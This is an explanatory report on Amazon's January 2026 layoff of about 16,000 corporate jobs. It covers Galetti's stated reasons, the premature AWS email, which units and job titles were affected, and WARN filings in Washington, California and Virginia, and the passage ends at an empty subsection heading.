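# Amazon's January 2026 layoffs: who was affected and on what terms

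## What did Amazon announce in January 2026?

Amazon is an American retail and cloud computing company with its main headquarters in Seattle. On 28 January 2026, it told staff that it was cutting about 16,000 jobs (the January round). Beth Galetti, who leads Amazon's human resources organisation, People Experience and Technology (PXT), announced the cuts in a message that Amazon published on its website the same day. She had announced a cut of about 14,000 jobs (the October round) in a similar message, also published by Amazon, on 28 October 2025. Both rounds affected the corporate workforce, meaning office and technical staff, and not the warehouse workers who make up most of Amazon's employees.

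Galetti's January message explained the cuts in one sentence, saying they continued Amazon's work of "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". Layers are the ranks of management between the chief executive and the people who do the work. Ownership, in Amazon's vocabulary, is roughly a person's or team's freedom to make a decision and responsibility for the result. Andy Jassy, the chief executive since 2021, had described the problem a week earlier at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (Nickelsburg, 2026) reports that he complained of "the pre-meeting for the pre-meeting for the meeting". Jassy said people had stopped bringing recommendations because they knew the decision would come three meetings later. He blamed hiring during the pandemic, and Amazon's headcount did roughly double between 2019 and 2024.

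Amazon did not give a financial reason for the layoffs. Its most recent quarterly profit had risen nearly 40%, to about $21 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs*.

Galetti said the second round came because many teams had settled their changes in October, while others "did not complete that work until now". Bloomberg's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said managers could choose between cutting in October and waiting until the new year. Reuters had reported in October that Amazon was aiming for about 30,000 cuts in all, a target that appears in neither of Galetti's messages. Her wording suggests that some teams ran late, while the sources describe something closer to two planned waves. The sources are anonymous, but the 14,000 cuts in October and 16,000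 in January add up to the total they gave three months ahead, which supports their account. Galetti had also written in October that Amazon expected to find more layers to remove in 2026, though she gave no size or date.

Amazon had explained a second round of layoffs this way before. In March 2023, two months after a larger round, Jassy announced 9,000 more cuts in *Update from CEO Andy Jassy on Amazon's operating plan* and wrote that some teams had not finished their analyses the previous autumn.

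In the January message, Galetti also offered most US staff 90 days to look for another job inside Amazon, with severance and other support for those who left. She wrote that Amazon would keep hiring in areas it considers strategic, and that broad cuts every few months were "not our plan".

She wrote only that the cuts would affect about 16,000 roles "across Amazon". She did not specify business units, countries or kinds of job, or use the word "corporate". An Amazon Canada spokesperson told CTV News that the figure was a global count of corporate employees, but declined to break it down by country, according to an editor's note on BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon bungles Wednesday layoff plan with misfired internal email* (2026). Any figure for a single unit or country therefore has to come from state filings, internal documents or people speaking to reporters.

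Galetti did not mention artificial intelligence in January, although Amazon's leaders had linked it to headcount before. In a June 2025 memo, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy on generative AI*, Jassy told staff to expect a smaller corporate workforce within a few years as AI made the company more efficient. In her October message, Galetti called the current generation of AI the most transformative technology since the internet and argued that Amazon needed a leaner organisation to keep up. Jassy then told investment analysts that the October round was "not even really AI-driven" and that the reason was culture. At Davos he said that Amazon was not replacing laid-off workers with AI. These statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the June forecast was about the next few years and the later denials were about particular cuts.

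### How large was the cut?

Amazon had about 1,576,000 full-time and part-time employees on 31 December 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. It last gave a public figure for corporate staff in early 2023, when it had around 350,000, according to GeekWire's *Amazon confirms 16,000 more job cuts, bringing total layoffs to 30,000*. Dividing the cuts by these two numbers gives the following shares.

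| Cut | Jobs | Share of about 350,000 corporate staff | Share of about 1,576,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| October round | 14,000 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| January round | 16,000 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Both rounds | 30,000 | 8.6% | 1.9% |

So the January round took roughly one corporate job in 22, and the two rounds together took about one in 12.

News reports usually gave a higher figure for the combined cut. Reuters' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI and efficiency* (2026) put it at "nearly 10%" of corporate staff, and Hallam's *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (2026) put it at almost 10%. These figures imply a corporate workforce of little more than 300,000.

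The 350,000 figure is old, which may explain much of the gap. It describes Amazon before an earlier wave of layoffs began in November 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to cut 9,000 more jobs, including at AWS and Twitch* (2023). Subtracting the 27,000 jobs cut in that wave leaves about 323,000. The two rounds together are 9.3% of that number, and the January round alone is 5.0%. This correction is rough because Amazon has since hired people and others have left voluntarily. The public numbers only support an estimate of between 8.5% and 10% for both rounds.

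In January 2023, Jassy announced in *Update from CEO Andy Jassy on role eliminations* that Amazon would cut just over 18,000 jobs, including those it had already cut in November 2022. Another 9,000 in March 2023 brought the total to 27,000, or 7.7% of the corporate staff at the time. The 30,000 cuts of 2025 and 2026 exceed that total by 11%, which is why both GeekWire and Reuters describe them as the largest layoff in Amazon's history. They are the largest only when the two rounds are added together, since the January 2026 round alone was about three-fifths the size of the 2022–23 layoffs.

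Adding the October and January figures may not give an exact total. In October, Galetti wrote of an "overall reduction" of about 14,000 roles, after cuts in some areas and hiring in others, which could be a net figure. In January, she gave the number of roles the cuts would affect, without subtracting any hiring. Both figures count jobs, and the number of people who left Amazon will be lower because some found other jobs there.

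### How did staff find out?

Most of the affected employees probably first read about the cuts in the news. On 22 January, six days before Galetti's message, Bloomberg reported that Amazon was preparing to cut thousands more corporate jobs. Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon plans thousands more corporate job cuts next week, sources say* (2026), published the same day, cited two people familiar with the plans. They expected a round about the size of October's, starting perhaps as early as Tuesday 27 January, and warned that the details could change. An Amazon spokesperson declined to comment. The sources were close on both size and date.

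Late on 27 January, the day it announced the closure of its Fresh and Go stores, Amazon itself gave away the news of the layoffs in an email to employees of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. They also received an invitation to a meeting the next morning. Colleen Aubrey, a senior vice president at AWS, signed the email. She wrote that "changes like this are hard on everyone" and that affected colleagues in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica had already been told they were losing their jobs.

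Amazon had not yet notified anyone of a layoff, or even confirmed that one was coming, Bensinger (2026) reported that evening in *Amazon bungles Wednesday layoff plan with misfired internal email*. Aubrey's email also referred to a post by Galetti that had not yet appeared on Amazon's website. These details are consistent with an email written to go out on Wednesday, after the notifications, but sent some hours too early. In internal chat messages that Bensinger saw, AWS employees said the meeting disappeared from their calendars almost immediately.

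Because of the mistake, AWS staff spent the night knowing from a senior executive's email that layoffs were happening, but not whose jobs would go. Reuters wrote that the email unsettled thousands of workers.

It also gave the layoffs a name, "Project Dawn", although reporters understood the name differently. Bensinger took it to mean the layoffs themselves. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026) gives it as the title of the cancelled meeting, and GeekWire, citing Business Insider, describes it as an internal efficiency initiative. It is unclear whether the name covered only the January round or the October one as well. The three countries Aubrey named are not a full list of where Amazon was cutting jobs, because she was writing to AWS staff about people who had supposedly been told already.

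Amazon began telling affected employees early on Wednesday 28 January, and Galetti's message went out the same morning. The gap was much longer in January 2023, when Jassy announced layoffs before anyone affected had been told because an employee had leaked the news outside the company. Amazon didn't start speaking to those affected until 18 January.

### When does a job cut take effect?

For most of the Americans involved, 28 January was the notification date, when Amazon told them it was eliminating their roles. Their employment ended on the separation date, about 90 days later or more. Between the two dates was a non-working notice period, during which they kept their pay and benefits but did no work. Matt McClain, who was laid off in October, told Nickelsburg that Amazon had informed him "that there was no longer a need to show up for work".

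Galetti announced the October round on 28 October 2025, and its 90 days on the payroll ended on Monday 26 January 2026. Two days later Amazon announced the January round, for which 90 days from the announcement ended on 28 April. A report of Amazon job losses in the last week of January 2026 might therefore be about people from the October round leaving the payroll, or people from the January round learning that they would. Many of the 14,000 people in the October round were presumably still on the payroll on 31 December, when Amazon counted its 1,576,000 employees, but the total is so large that including them hardly changes the percentages.

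The two dates matter most for reading WARN notices, which are the main public record of where Amazon cut jobs in the United States. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to warn workers and the state before a mass layoff or site closure, generally at least 60 days ahead. Some states have similar laws. A notice typically gives the place of work, the number of jobs and the date they will start to end, and many states publish the notices they receive. A notice published in January can therefore describe jobs that end in April or later.

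On the morning of the announcement, nobody outside Amazon could say how many of the 16,000 jobs were in Washington, its home state. GeekWire reported that the number would come from Amazon's filing with the state's Employment Security Department. The October round cut 2,303 jobs in Washington, about one in six of those cut worldwide. Such filings will not add up to 16,000, because the law does not cover jobs abroad and an employer may not have to report a small cut at a single site.

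## Which business units and kinds of job were cut?

Reporters have named several of the units and teams that lost staff in the January round, but have given almost no numbers for them. State filings give exact numbers and job titles, but many parts of Amazon use titles such as "software development engineer". Amazon cut jobs at AWS and cut hundreds of software engineers in Washington state, but these sources don't show how many of those engineers worked for AWS.

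The first list of units came out six days before the announcement. Reuters' *Amazon plans thousands more corporate job cuts next week, say sources* cited two unnamed people who expected cuts in AWS, retail, Prime Video and PXT, and it warned that the full scope was unclear. Later articles often repeat this list. Chain Store Age printed it after the announcement but credited Reuters, so it isn't a second source. The two people were right about the size and date of the round, which is a reason to take their list of units seriously. But they were describing a plan, and later evidence is much better for some units than for others.

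### AWS

AWS is the only unit on the list where Amazon itself confirmed cuts. Colleen Aubrey had already revealed them in an email sent by mistake on 27 January. She and Prasad Kalyanaraman, the vice president of AWS infrastructure, then signed a memo telling AWS staff that the layoffs would help AWS prepare for the future "while staying nimble". CRN's *AWS Layoffs Hit US And Canada Employees As Amazon Sheds 16,000 Jobs* reports that Amazon confirmed the memo was authentic, but that AWS would not say how many of its employees were losing their jobs, what roles they held or which parts of the business they worked in.

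The names of particular teams come from Business Insider, which saw internal messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Mediaweek's *Amazon axes 16,000 corporate roles worldwide* (2026) summarises them. At AWS, the messages pointed to cuts in parts of the following:

- Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models
- Redshift, a data warehouse, meaning a database built for analysing very large amounts of information
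- ProServe, a group of consultants who help customers use AWS

Chat messages like these are probably reliable on whether a team lost people, since colleagues notice who has gone. They are much less useful for judging how many, and Mediaweek's summary does not indicate how many people Bedrock lost. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Reuters also found cuts in several AWS units, but does not name the units.

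Bedrock is the most surprising of the three names, because Amazon was spending heavily on AI at the time and Galetti had written that it would keep hiring in strategic areas. The messages don't contradict her, since Amazon could cut some jobs at Bedrock while hiring for others, but they suggest that working on an AI product didn't guarantee that an employee would keep their job.

Long hours did not protect one AWS security engineer, who spoke anonymously to The Seattle Times. In *Amazon cuts thousands of jobs, leaving workers feeling 'expendable'*, Halverson reports that the engineer worked 80 hours a week instead of 40 in the three months between the rounds. At 3 a.m. on 28 January, his phone prompted him to re-enter his Amazon password, which no longer worked, and he learned from his email that he had been laid off. Amazon had not described either round as a response to poor performance.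 Halverson found little transparency for ordinary workers about the January cuts, and Galetti did not explain in her message how managers chose whose roles to eliminate.

The job cuts listed in the Washington filing include solutions architects, who typically design cloud systems for customers, and partner sales managers. Both jobs are common at AWS, but the titles alone don't prove that these people worked there.

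### Retail

In the retail business, the Slack messages pointed to cuts in Prime, the paid membership programme, and in Delivery Experience, which works on the last mile (the final stretch of a parcel's journey to the customer). Reuters separately reported cuts in last-mile delivery teams, according to SiliconANGLE. Last-mile delivery is the best-supported of the retail cuts because two news organisations reported it, apparently from different sources. The people affected were corporate staff working on delivery, not drivers.

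About 400 people in Washington lost their jobs through the closure of the 72 Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops, but GeekWire treats those cuts as separate from the corporate layoffs. Including them can make the corporate retail cuts look better documented than they are.

The other set comes from the October round. *Amazon Begins Largest Layoffs in Company History Today*, an International Business Times UK article on the January layoffs, puts the retail arm's share of US layoffs at more than 80%. That figure is for October, and it counts human resources and logistics as retail, along with online shopping. Amazon has not published a split between retail and AWS for January, and the October figure is a poor guide to it because the two rounds cut different kinds of job.

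### Prime Video and human resources

Cuts at Prime Video, Amazon's film and television service, are likely, but the evidence is thin and their size is unknown. Reuters' sources expected cuts there, and on the day of the announcement SiliconANGLE cited Reuters as reporting that the restructuring did affect teams working on Prime Video. That report is firmer than a forecast, but it comes from one news agency and gives no figure or team name. The "Prime" in the Slack messages shouldn't count as support, because Mediaweek lists it among the retail teams. Cuts in consumer devices and advertising, which Reuters also named that day, are also likely, and their size is unknown too.

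The public Washington filing does include human resources (HR) jobs, the kind of work PXT does, according to GeekWire. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* groups HR assistants with executive assistants and administrative support staff, and counts dozens of people in the whole group. Most HR assistants presumably worked for PXT.

However, counting HR titles would not capture all of PXT's job losses. PXT had more than 10,000 employees worldwide in October 2025, including technology staff and a large recruiting team, according to Fortune (2025). If Amazon cut a software engineer who built hiring tools for PXT, the filing would list only the title "software engineer".

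PXT may have lost more jobs in the October round than in January. Fortune reported two weeks before the October round that cuts to PXT were coming, and Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025) described recruiting and engineering as particularly hard hit. GeekWire found a significant number of recruiters and HR staff on Washington's October list. Neither GeekWire nor CRN mentions recruiters in its account of the January list.

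### Which job titles appear in the Washington filing?

Amazon's Washington list includes job titles because the state requires them in addition to a headcount, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*. The list covers 2,198 people, about one in seven of those whose jobs Amazon cut worldwide. Some of them may have stayed at Amazon, because anyone who secured an internal transfer before the separation date would not be laid off, according to the filing.

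More than half of the cuts were in Amazon's core product and engineering organisations, according to GeekWire, which means at least 1,100 jobs. Software development had the most cuts, and many engineering managers, program managers and technical product staff also lost their jobs. The rest were in business intelligence, sales, marketing, infrastructure, quality assurance, HR, design and other support work.

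CRN reports that software development engineers at levels I, II and III had some of the largest reductions, with hundreds of jobs cut across the three levels. Level I is the entry grade and level III is for senior engineers. Neither CRN nor GeekWire gives a count for each level, so it is unclear from their reports whether junior or senior engineers fared worse. CRN counts hundreds more cuts in a mixed group that includes data engineers, security engineers, quality assurance engineers and front-end engineers, who build the parts of a website or app that users see. It also lists applied scientists, research scientists, economists, business analysts and designers.

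The large number of engineers who lost their jobs does not establish that AI was taking over their work. Engineers also topped the October list, and GeekWire mentioned those cuts alongside the spread of AI coding tools, including Amazon's own tool, Kiro. Halverson says instead that technology companies are moving money from staff to data centres and other AI infrastructure. The job titles fit either explanation, and would also fit an even cut across the headquarters if engineers were already the largest group there. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what share of Amazon's Washington staff were engineers before the layoffs, but the filing lists only the people who lost their jobs.

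### How did the January cuts differ from October's?

Washington received a similar list for the October round. The two totals are close, but the mix of jobs changed. The table draws on accounts of the two lists by GeekWire and CRN.

| Type of job | October round, 2,303 jobs in Washington | January round, 2,198 jobs in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | Largest group, more than 600 | Largest group, in the hundreds |
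| Managers | More than 500 manager-level titles | Many "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles, no total given |
| Recruiting and HR | A significant number | HR among the smaller groups |
| Legal, tax and advertising sales | Present | Largely absent |
| Gaming | Affected | Not singled out |

January's cuts fell more heavily than October's on the people who build Amazon's technology, and less heavily on support and commercial staff. Engineers were the largest group both times, making up just over a quarter of the Washington layoffs in October.

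Reuters named advertising among the affected units, but the January list includes almost no advertising sales jobs. Both can be true, because an advertising business also employs engineers, who would be listed under engineering titles, and Amazon may have cut sales staff outside Washington.

The two rounds differed most clearly in gaming. In October, Steve Boom, the vice president responsible for audio, games and the streaming service Twitch, announced in a memo "significant role reductions" at the games offices in Irvine and San Diego and in the central publishing group. Amazon would also do less work on big-budget games, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Makes ‘Significant’ Cuts in Video-Game Division* (2025). The closest equivalent in January was a report by the Bloomberg journalist Jason Schreier that Christoph Hartmann, the head of Amazon Game Studios, was leaving. 80 Level pointed out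 that Schreier was the only source and that it was unclear whether Hartmann's exit was related to the layoffs.

One possible reason for the shift is that managers could reportedly choose which round to cut in, and the heads of the large engineering groups tended to wait until January. This is a guess, since Bloomberg did not say which managers chose which date, and Galetti did not say which teams had finished late.

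### Did Amazon remove layers of management?

Galetti said Amazon made both rounds of cuts because it had too many layers. Jassy explained the idea to investment analysts in October, as reported in CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters*. He said that a company that grows quickly adds layers of managers, which can leave the staff below them with less ownership. He wanted those staff to make most of the "two-way door" decisions, Amazon's term for choices that are easy to reverse. That reasoning implies that Amazon would cut managers more heavily than individual contributors, the employees who supervise nobody.

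The January filing offers some support for this. GeekWire found a significant number of "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in software and product teams, and took them as a sign that Amazon was cutting oversight roles as well as individual contributors. Judging by their names, neither is the lowest grade of manager, so one would expect a company that wanted fewer ranks to cut these jobs. CRN found senior managers in software development, data engineering, program management and applied science, and directors of finance, software development, research science, design and creative marketing, but it does not say how many people held each title.

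Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) went further and called Amazon the latest company to "target managers for layoffs". The filings don't establish that, partly because many people with "manager" in their title have no staff. A product manager decides what a product should do, and a program manager coordinates work between teams, often without being anyone's boss. CRN wrote that Amazon had cut hundreds of managers in Washington, but its examples include product managers, technical program managers, risk managers and customer success managers. Of the jobs it lists, software development manager most clearly involves supervising people.

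Seniority can also be mistaken for management, since a principal engineer or designer may manage nobody. Both Washington lists include senior and principal employees, and GeekWire said of the October list that cuts at these levels fit the drive against bureaucracy. In January, International Business Times UK repeated the October figure that mid-level managers held more than 78% of the eliminated jobs. That figure covers employees at grades L5 to L7, which at Amazon include experienced individual contributors as well as managers.

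GeekWire found more than 500 manager-level titles among the 2,303 people on the October list, or about 22%. Software engineers outnumbered them. If the count includes product and program managers, the share who supervised people was lower. The January reports give no total for managers, so it is unclear whether their share rose or fell.

Managers could be a minority of those laid off and still have been cut disproportionately, if they made up an even smaller share of the staff. Amazon has not said what share of its corporate staff were managers before the January round, so the two shares cannot be compared. In a hypothetical department of 1,000 people with 125 managers, there are seven individual contributors for every manager. Suppose the company cuts 50 jobs, about the proportion that Amazon cut in January. If managers hold 11 of those jobs, the same 22% share as in October, the department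 keeps 114 managers and 836 others, and the ratio rises to 7.3. If managers hold only six, roughly their share of the department, the ratio stays at about seven. The example suggests that a cut of this size would change the ratio only slightly, even if it fell quite heavily on managers.

Amazon can cut managers without removing a layer of management. If two managers of the same rank each run a team, and Amazon removes one and gives both teams to the other, the engineers on those teams are still the same number of steps from the chief executive. A layer disappears only when the removed manager's staff start reporting to that manager's former boss. A list of job titles doesn't show which of these happened, because it doesn't include who reported to whom.

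Some of the cuts had little to do with reducing layers of management. Amazon shrank its games division in October partly because it wanted to make fewer big-budget games, which would have eliminated jobs however few layers the division had. CRN read dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who lost their jobs in that round, including a recruiter who had worked at Amazon for four years, an applied scientist in a visual search group that she described as "deeply affected", and a principal designer with almost ten years at the company. People who post about a layoff are not a representative sample, but these are mostly specialists, and removing them seems unlikely to shorten a chain of command.

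Galetti's explanation is therefore partly right for January. Amazon did cut managers in its software and product teams, including some senior ones. But she also gave reducing bureaucracy as a reason, which is broad enough to apply to almost any job. Checking her narrower claim about layers would require figures from before and after the cuts on how many people each manager supervised, or how many ranks separated Jassy from an ordinary engineer, and her message includes neither.

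## What did the Washington and California filings report?

Amazon would not say where the 16,000 jobs were. Dailyfly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs* reports that when The Center Square, a news service, asked how many were in the Seattle area, Amazon spokesperson Zoë Hoffmann replied, "We aren't breaking down by city". But by the end of that week Amazon had sent WARN notices to Washington and California. These filings clearly cover the January round and together include 3,223 people, about a fifth of the 16,000.

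### Washington

Amazon's Washington notice of 30 January covers 2,198 people, or 13.7% of the worldwide cut. More than 1,400 of them worked in Seattle. About 630 worked in Bellevue, just east of Seattle, where GeekWire reports that Amazon has been adding office space.

That leaves at most about 170 people elsewhere. Halverson's *Amazon lays off almost 2,200 Seattle-area employees* describes the whole group as Seattle-area staff, which is nearly right. WARN Firehose (2026), a website that collects layoff notices, also lists Redmond, Kent, Sumner, DuPont, Arlington, Spokane and Pasco. The last two are on the other side of the state, but Dailyfly's *Amazon Files Notice for over 2,000 Job Cuts in Washington State* (2026) mentions only King, Pierce and Snohomish counties, which are all around Seattle, so one of the two lists must be wrong or incomplete. Neither source gives a count for the smaller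 places.

Amazon has more than 50,000 corporate staff in the Seattle region, according to GeekWire. The 2,198 people are therefore at most 4.4% of that group, while the layoffs worldwide covered 4.6% of corporate staff. The headquarters region seems to have lost roughly its proportional share of jobs, since both staff totals are too rough for the small difference to mean much.

Amazon wrote in the notice that separations would begin on 28 April and continue through late June. It said it was giving everyone at least 90 days' notice, although the law requires only 60. GeekWire and Dailyfly both report the June date, but neither explains why some people would stay on the payroll up to two months longer than others.

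### California

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) publishes a list of the WARN notices it receives. The California EDD list has 27 entries for Amazon offices, covering 1,025 people, or 6.4% of the worldwide cut. Amazon dated all 27 notices 29 January, and each entry gives 28 April as the effective date. Adding up the entries by city gives these totals:

| City | Offices | People |
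|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2 | 103 |
| Sunnyvale | 6 | 272 |
| Santa Clara | 3 | 233 |
| East Palo Alto | 1 | 89 |
| Mountain View | 1 | 72 |
| Santa Monica | 3 | 93 |
| Irvine | 5 | 89 |
| San Diego | 6 | 74 |
| **Total** | **27** | **1,025** |

Three-quarters of the California cuts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 103 in San Francisco and 666 at 11 offices to the south. Sunnyvale and Santa Clara, neighbouring cities in Silicon Valley, accounted for almost half the state total. The largest cut at a single address was 141 people, at an office on Olcott Street in Santa Clara.

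Amazon cut 256 jobs at 14 offices in Southern California. Nearly all the Santa Monica cuts were at two addresses, with 46 people at one and 45 at the other. The largest cut at a single Irvine office was 34 people. San Diego's 74 cuts included 38 people at one office and 13 at a WeWork shared office. Amazon had cut games jobs in Irvine and San Diego in October, but the state's list doesn't include teams or job titles, so it doesn't show whether the January cuts affected the games division again.

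The news site SFGate read the notices themselves, which include job titles. Briefly's *Huge Amazon layoff hits 27 California offices*, a summary of SFGate's report, gives the same Bay Area figures and adds that the layoffs hit software engineers particularly hard. None of the notices announced an office closure.

Some other totals for the two states are much higher. Miami Herald's *Amazon layoffs hit four states this week*, a Newsweek article from late April, gives 4,865 layoffs in California and about 2,600 in Washington. Both totals include workers at the grocery stores Amazon was closing, who make up most of the California figure. Washington lost more than twice as many corporate jobs as California, although TechRepublic's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Thousands Across Multiple States as Fresh Stores Close* (2026) concluded from these totals that California appeared to be the hardest-hit state.

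Websites that collect WARN notices can also get the count wrong. The *Amazon* page on US WARN layoff notices shows only eight of the 27 California office entries, and those eight cover 433 people. The missing entries all have a building code after Amazon's name, such as "SJC25", which is probably why the site missed them. WARN Firehose overcounts, listing Washington's 2,198 people twice in the same week.

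### When does an employer have to file a notice?

Federal law requires employers to report a layoff if at least 500 full-time employees lose their jobs at one site within 30 days. A layoff of 50 to 499 people must be reported only if they make up at least a third of the staff there, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report* (2025). No California office on the list had close to 500 job cuts. Under federal law alone, Amazon might not have had to report any of the California cuts.

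Both states have a lower threshold for requiring notice. Washington's law, the Securing Timely Notification and Benefits for Laid-Off Employees Act, took effect on 27 July 2025. It applies to employers with at least 50 full-time employees in the state and requires 60 days' notice when 50 or more full-time employees will lose their jobs within 30 days, regardless of their share of the staff.

It is less clear whether those 50 people must all work in the same place. The Washington Employment Security Department tells employers that they must, but the legal definition of a mass layoff, reproduced by CounselStack, contains no such requirement. The law firm Seyfarth concludes in *Workforce Reductions in Washington* (2026) that layoffs at several sites may be added together. The law's wording supports this reading, which would also explain why Amazon's notice includes small numbers of people far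 from its main offices.

California's law covers workplaces with 75 or more employees. It requires 60 days' notice of a layoff of 50 or more people within 30 days, again regardless of their share of the staff, according to California EDD's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)*. Unlike Washington, California requires all 50 to work at a single workplace, which Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) calls a "covered establishment".

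Only seven of the 27 Amazon offices lost 50 people or more. The other 20 lost 413 people in total, and three of those lost one person each. Amazon may have reported these smaller layoffs out of caution. It wrote in its Washington letter, quoted in TelecomLive's *Amazon layoffs*, that it was giving notice under "any possible obligation" in federal and state law. Washington officials tell employers to report a layoff if they are in doubt.

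Alternatively, Amazon may have treated all its offices in a city as one workplace. Every city on the California list had at least 72 layoffs, which is consistent with Amazon counting layoffs by city and leaving out cities with fewer than 50. In that case, the real California total would be higher than 1,025. The list alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

California also requires notice when a covered workplace closes, no matter how few people lose their jobs. The list includes no office closures, so it is fairly good evidence that Amazon did not close a large California office in this round.

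### What does a notice have to include?

Both states require employers to report the address of the workplace, a company contact, the job titles affected, the expected dates of the job losses and whether the cuts are permanent. California also requires the number of people in each job title at each location. Washington also requires the names and home addresses of the people affected, and asks whether the employer is moving the work elsewhere or giving it to contractors. Neither state asks which business unit an employee worked for.

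The Washington Employment Security Department removes employees' details before it publishes a notice. When Amazon filed in January, the law also required employers to name affected employees in the notices they gave to staff. According to Seyfarth, lawmakers dropped that requirement later in the 2026 session and made the names and addresses that employers send to the state exempt from public records requests.

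California's rules for layoff notices changed on 1 January 2026, four weeks before Amazon filed. Employers must now state whether they will arrange job-search help and other services through the local workforce board, through another organisation or not at all. California EDD's *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026) explains that notices must also describe CalFresh, the state's food assistance programme.

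Washington's law also bars employers from including anyone on paid family or medical leave in a mass layoff, with a few exceptions, such as natural disasters. The 2,198 people should therefore not include anyone who was on such leave at the time.

### Are remote workers included?

Washington's law defines an employee as someone employed in the state and doesn't require them to work at an office, so people who work from home in Washington count. Halverson and WARN Firehose both indicate that Amazon's notice includes remote staff. Their number is unknown, but it is at most about 170 if the reported Seattle and Bellevue totals include only people who worked there. The definition is less clear about people who live in another state and report to a Seattle team.

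The California list has no separate entry for Amazon's remote employees, although it has one for some other companies, such as Pinterest, which reported four that same week. Amazon may have counted its remote staff at their teams' offices or left them out. The number is probably small, because Amazon has required corporate staff to work in the office five days a week since 2025.

### How many people actually left?

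The filings count people Amazon expected to lose their jobs, including any who later transferred to another role at the company, so they probably overstate how many left. The transfer rate is unknown, but if one in ten people in Washington had transferred, about 1,980 would have left instead of 2,198.

Public records are unlikely to show how many people actually left. Washington requires employers to give further notice if they postpone a layoff, but the legislature's summary of the law doesn't mention a duty to report that fewer people left than expected.

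The first separations were due on Tuesday 28 April. TechRepublic reported the next day that the layoffs had taken effect, but its numbers came from the WARN notices via Newsweek, so they are the January estimates, not a count of people who left. Newsweek wrote as though all the Washington job losses would happen that Tuesday, although Amazon's schedule ran until late June. Some people in California may also have left later, since the state's list allows only one date per entry.

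### What was the effect on the Seattle area?

Amazon had already cut 2,303 jobs in Washington in October, and the January round brought the state total to about 4,500 in just over three months. That equals roughly 9% of Amazon's corporate staff in the Seattle region, before subtracting anyone who found another job at the company.

Halverson reports that the technology industry had laid off almost 9,800 workers in Washington since January 2025. Amazon's two rounds make up nearly half of that total, assuming it includes both in full. Microsoft cut more than 3,200 jobs in the state in 2025, and T-Mobile announced 393 job cuts on the day Amazon's filing became public.

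The Seattle area lost 12,900 jobs across all sectors in 2025, its first annual fall since 2009, according to Puget Sound Regional Council figures reported by GeekWire. Amazon's January round can't have contributed to that loss, because nobody in it left the payroll before 2026. Most people in the October round were probably still being paid at the end of 2025 too. If the council counted jobs in the usual way, by who was on a payroll, nearly all of Amazon's 4,500 cuts would appear in its 2026 figures.

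The effect on local businesses is harder to measure. Jon Scholes, president of the Downtown Seattle Association, said a workforce change of this size "has ripple effects on the community", but gave no estimate. Small businesses near Amazon's offices had welcomed its return-to-office rule, so they had reason to worry about losing customers. GeekWire warned that the layoffs could hurt the market for office space, where vacancy rates were already at a record high before the January round.

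Mark Harmsworth of the Washington Policy Center, a think tank, blamed AI and normal downsizing for the technology layoffs. He also told The Center Square that technology companies were considering moving employees to other states, and warned of larger cuts if Washington's lawmakers pursued new taxes. There is little sign in Amazon's January cuts that the company was already leaving Washington, since the state had about 14% of the cuts and the Seattle region had about 14% of the corporate staff. However, a company can also move jobs by hiring elsewhere, which a layoff notice would not show.

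## What do the Virginia and New Jersey filings cover, and which other filings get mixed in?

Amazon also sent WARN notices to Virginia and New Jersey in the last week of January 2026, but both mainly cover grocery stores. On 27 January, the day before it announced the January round, Amazon said it was closing all its Amazon Fresh supermarkets and Amazon Go convenience stores. The store jobs were due to end at almost the same time as the corporate jobs. Several tallies of the round include the store jobs, although they aren't part of the 16,000 corporate jobs.

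### Virginia

Amazon wrote to Virginia officials on 28 January 2026 to give notice of layoffs for 691 people. The attached list of job titles shows that these were not Virginia's part of the corporate layoffs, though anyone who saw only the date and total could easily think they were. The body of the letter doesn't mention groceries and lists five "facilities" by building code and address.

| Location | Store associates | Food production associates | Managers | Total |
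|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandria | 114 | 45 | 6 | 165 |
| Lorton | 114 | 24 | 6 | 144 |
| Falls Church | 99 | 33 | 2 | 134 |
| Fairfax | 90 | 30 | 4 | 124 |
| Franconia | 91 | 27 | 6 | 124 |
| **Total** | **508** | **159** | **24** | **691** |

Judging by their titles, about 97% of these people served customers, stocked shelves or prepared food. All but one of the managers ran stores. The other, a senior manager for "grocery process" support at the Fairfax site, is the only person on the list who might have had something like an office job. The Miami Herald's Newsweek article also identifies the five sites as Amazon Fresh stores.

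Amazon wrote that the first jobs would end on 27 April, one day before the date in the corporate notices, which matches the one-day gap between the two announcements.

No Virginia notice for the January round has turned up. Layoff Alert, a website that lists Amazon's notices across the country, has only two from Virginia with separation dates in 2026. One is for the five stores, and the other is for a site in Sterling, near Washington Dulles airport, where the state workforce agency recorded 247 job losses (Virginia Works, 2025). The Sterling jobs ended on 30 January, two days after Galetti's message, but Amazon had given notice of that closure on 14 November 2025 (Andrews, 2025). Websites like Layoff Alert do miss notices, so the lack of a listing is good evidence, but not proof, that Amazon made no corporate filing in Virginia.

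#### Could Amazon have cut jobs at HQ2 without filing?

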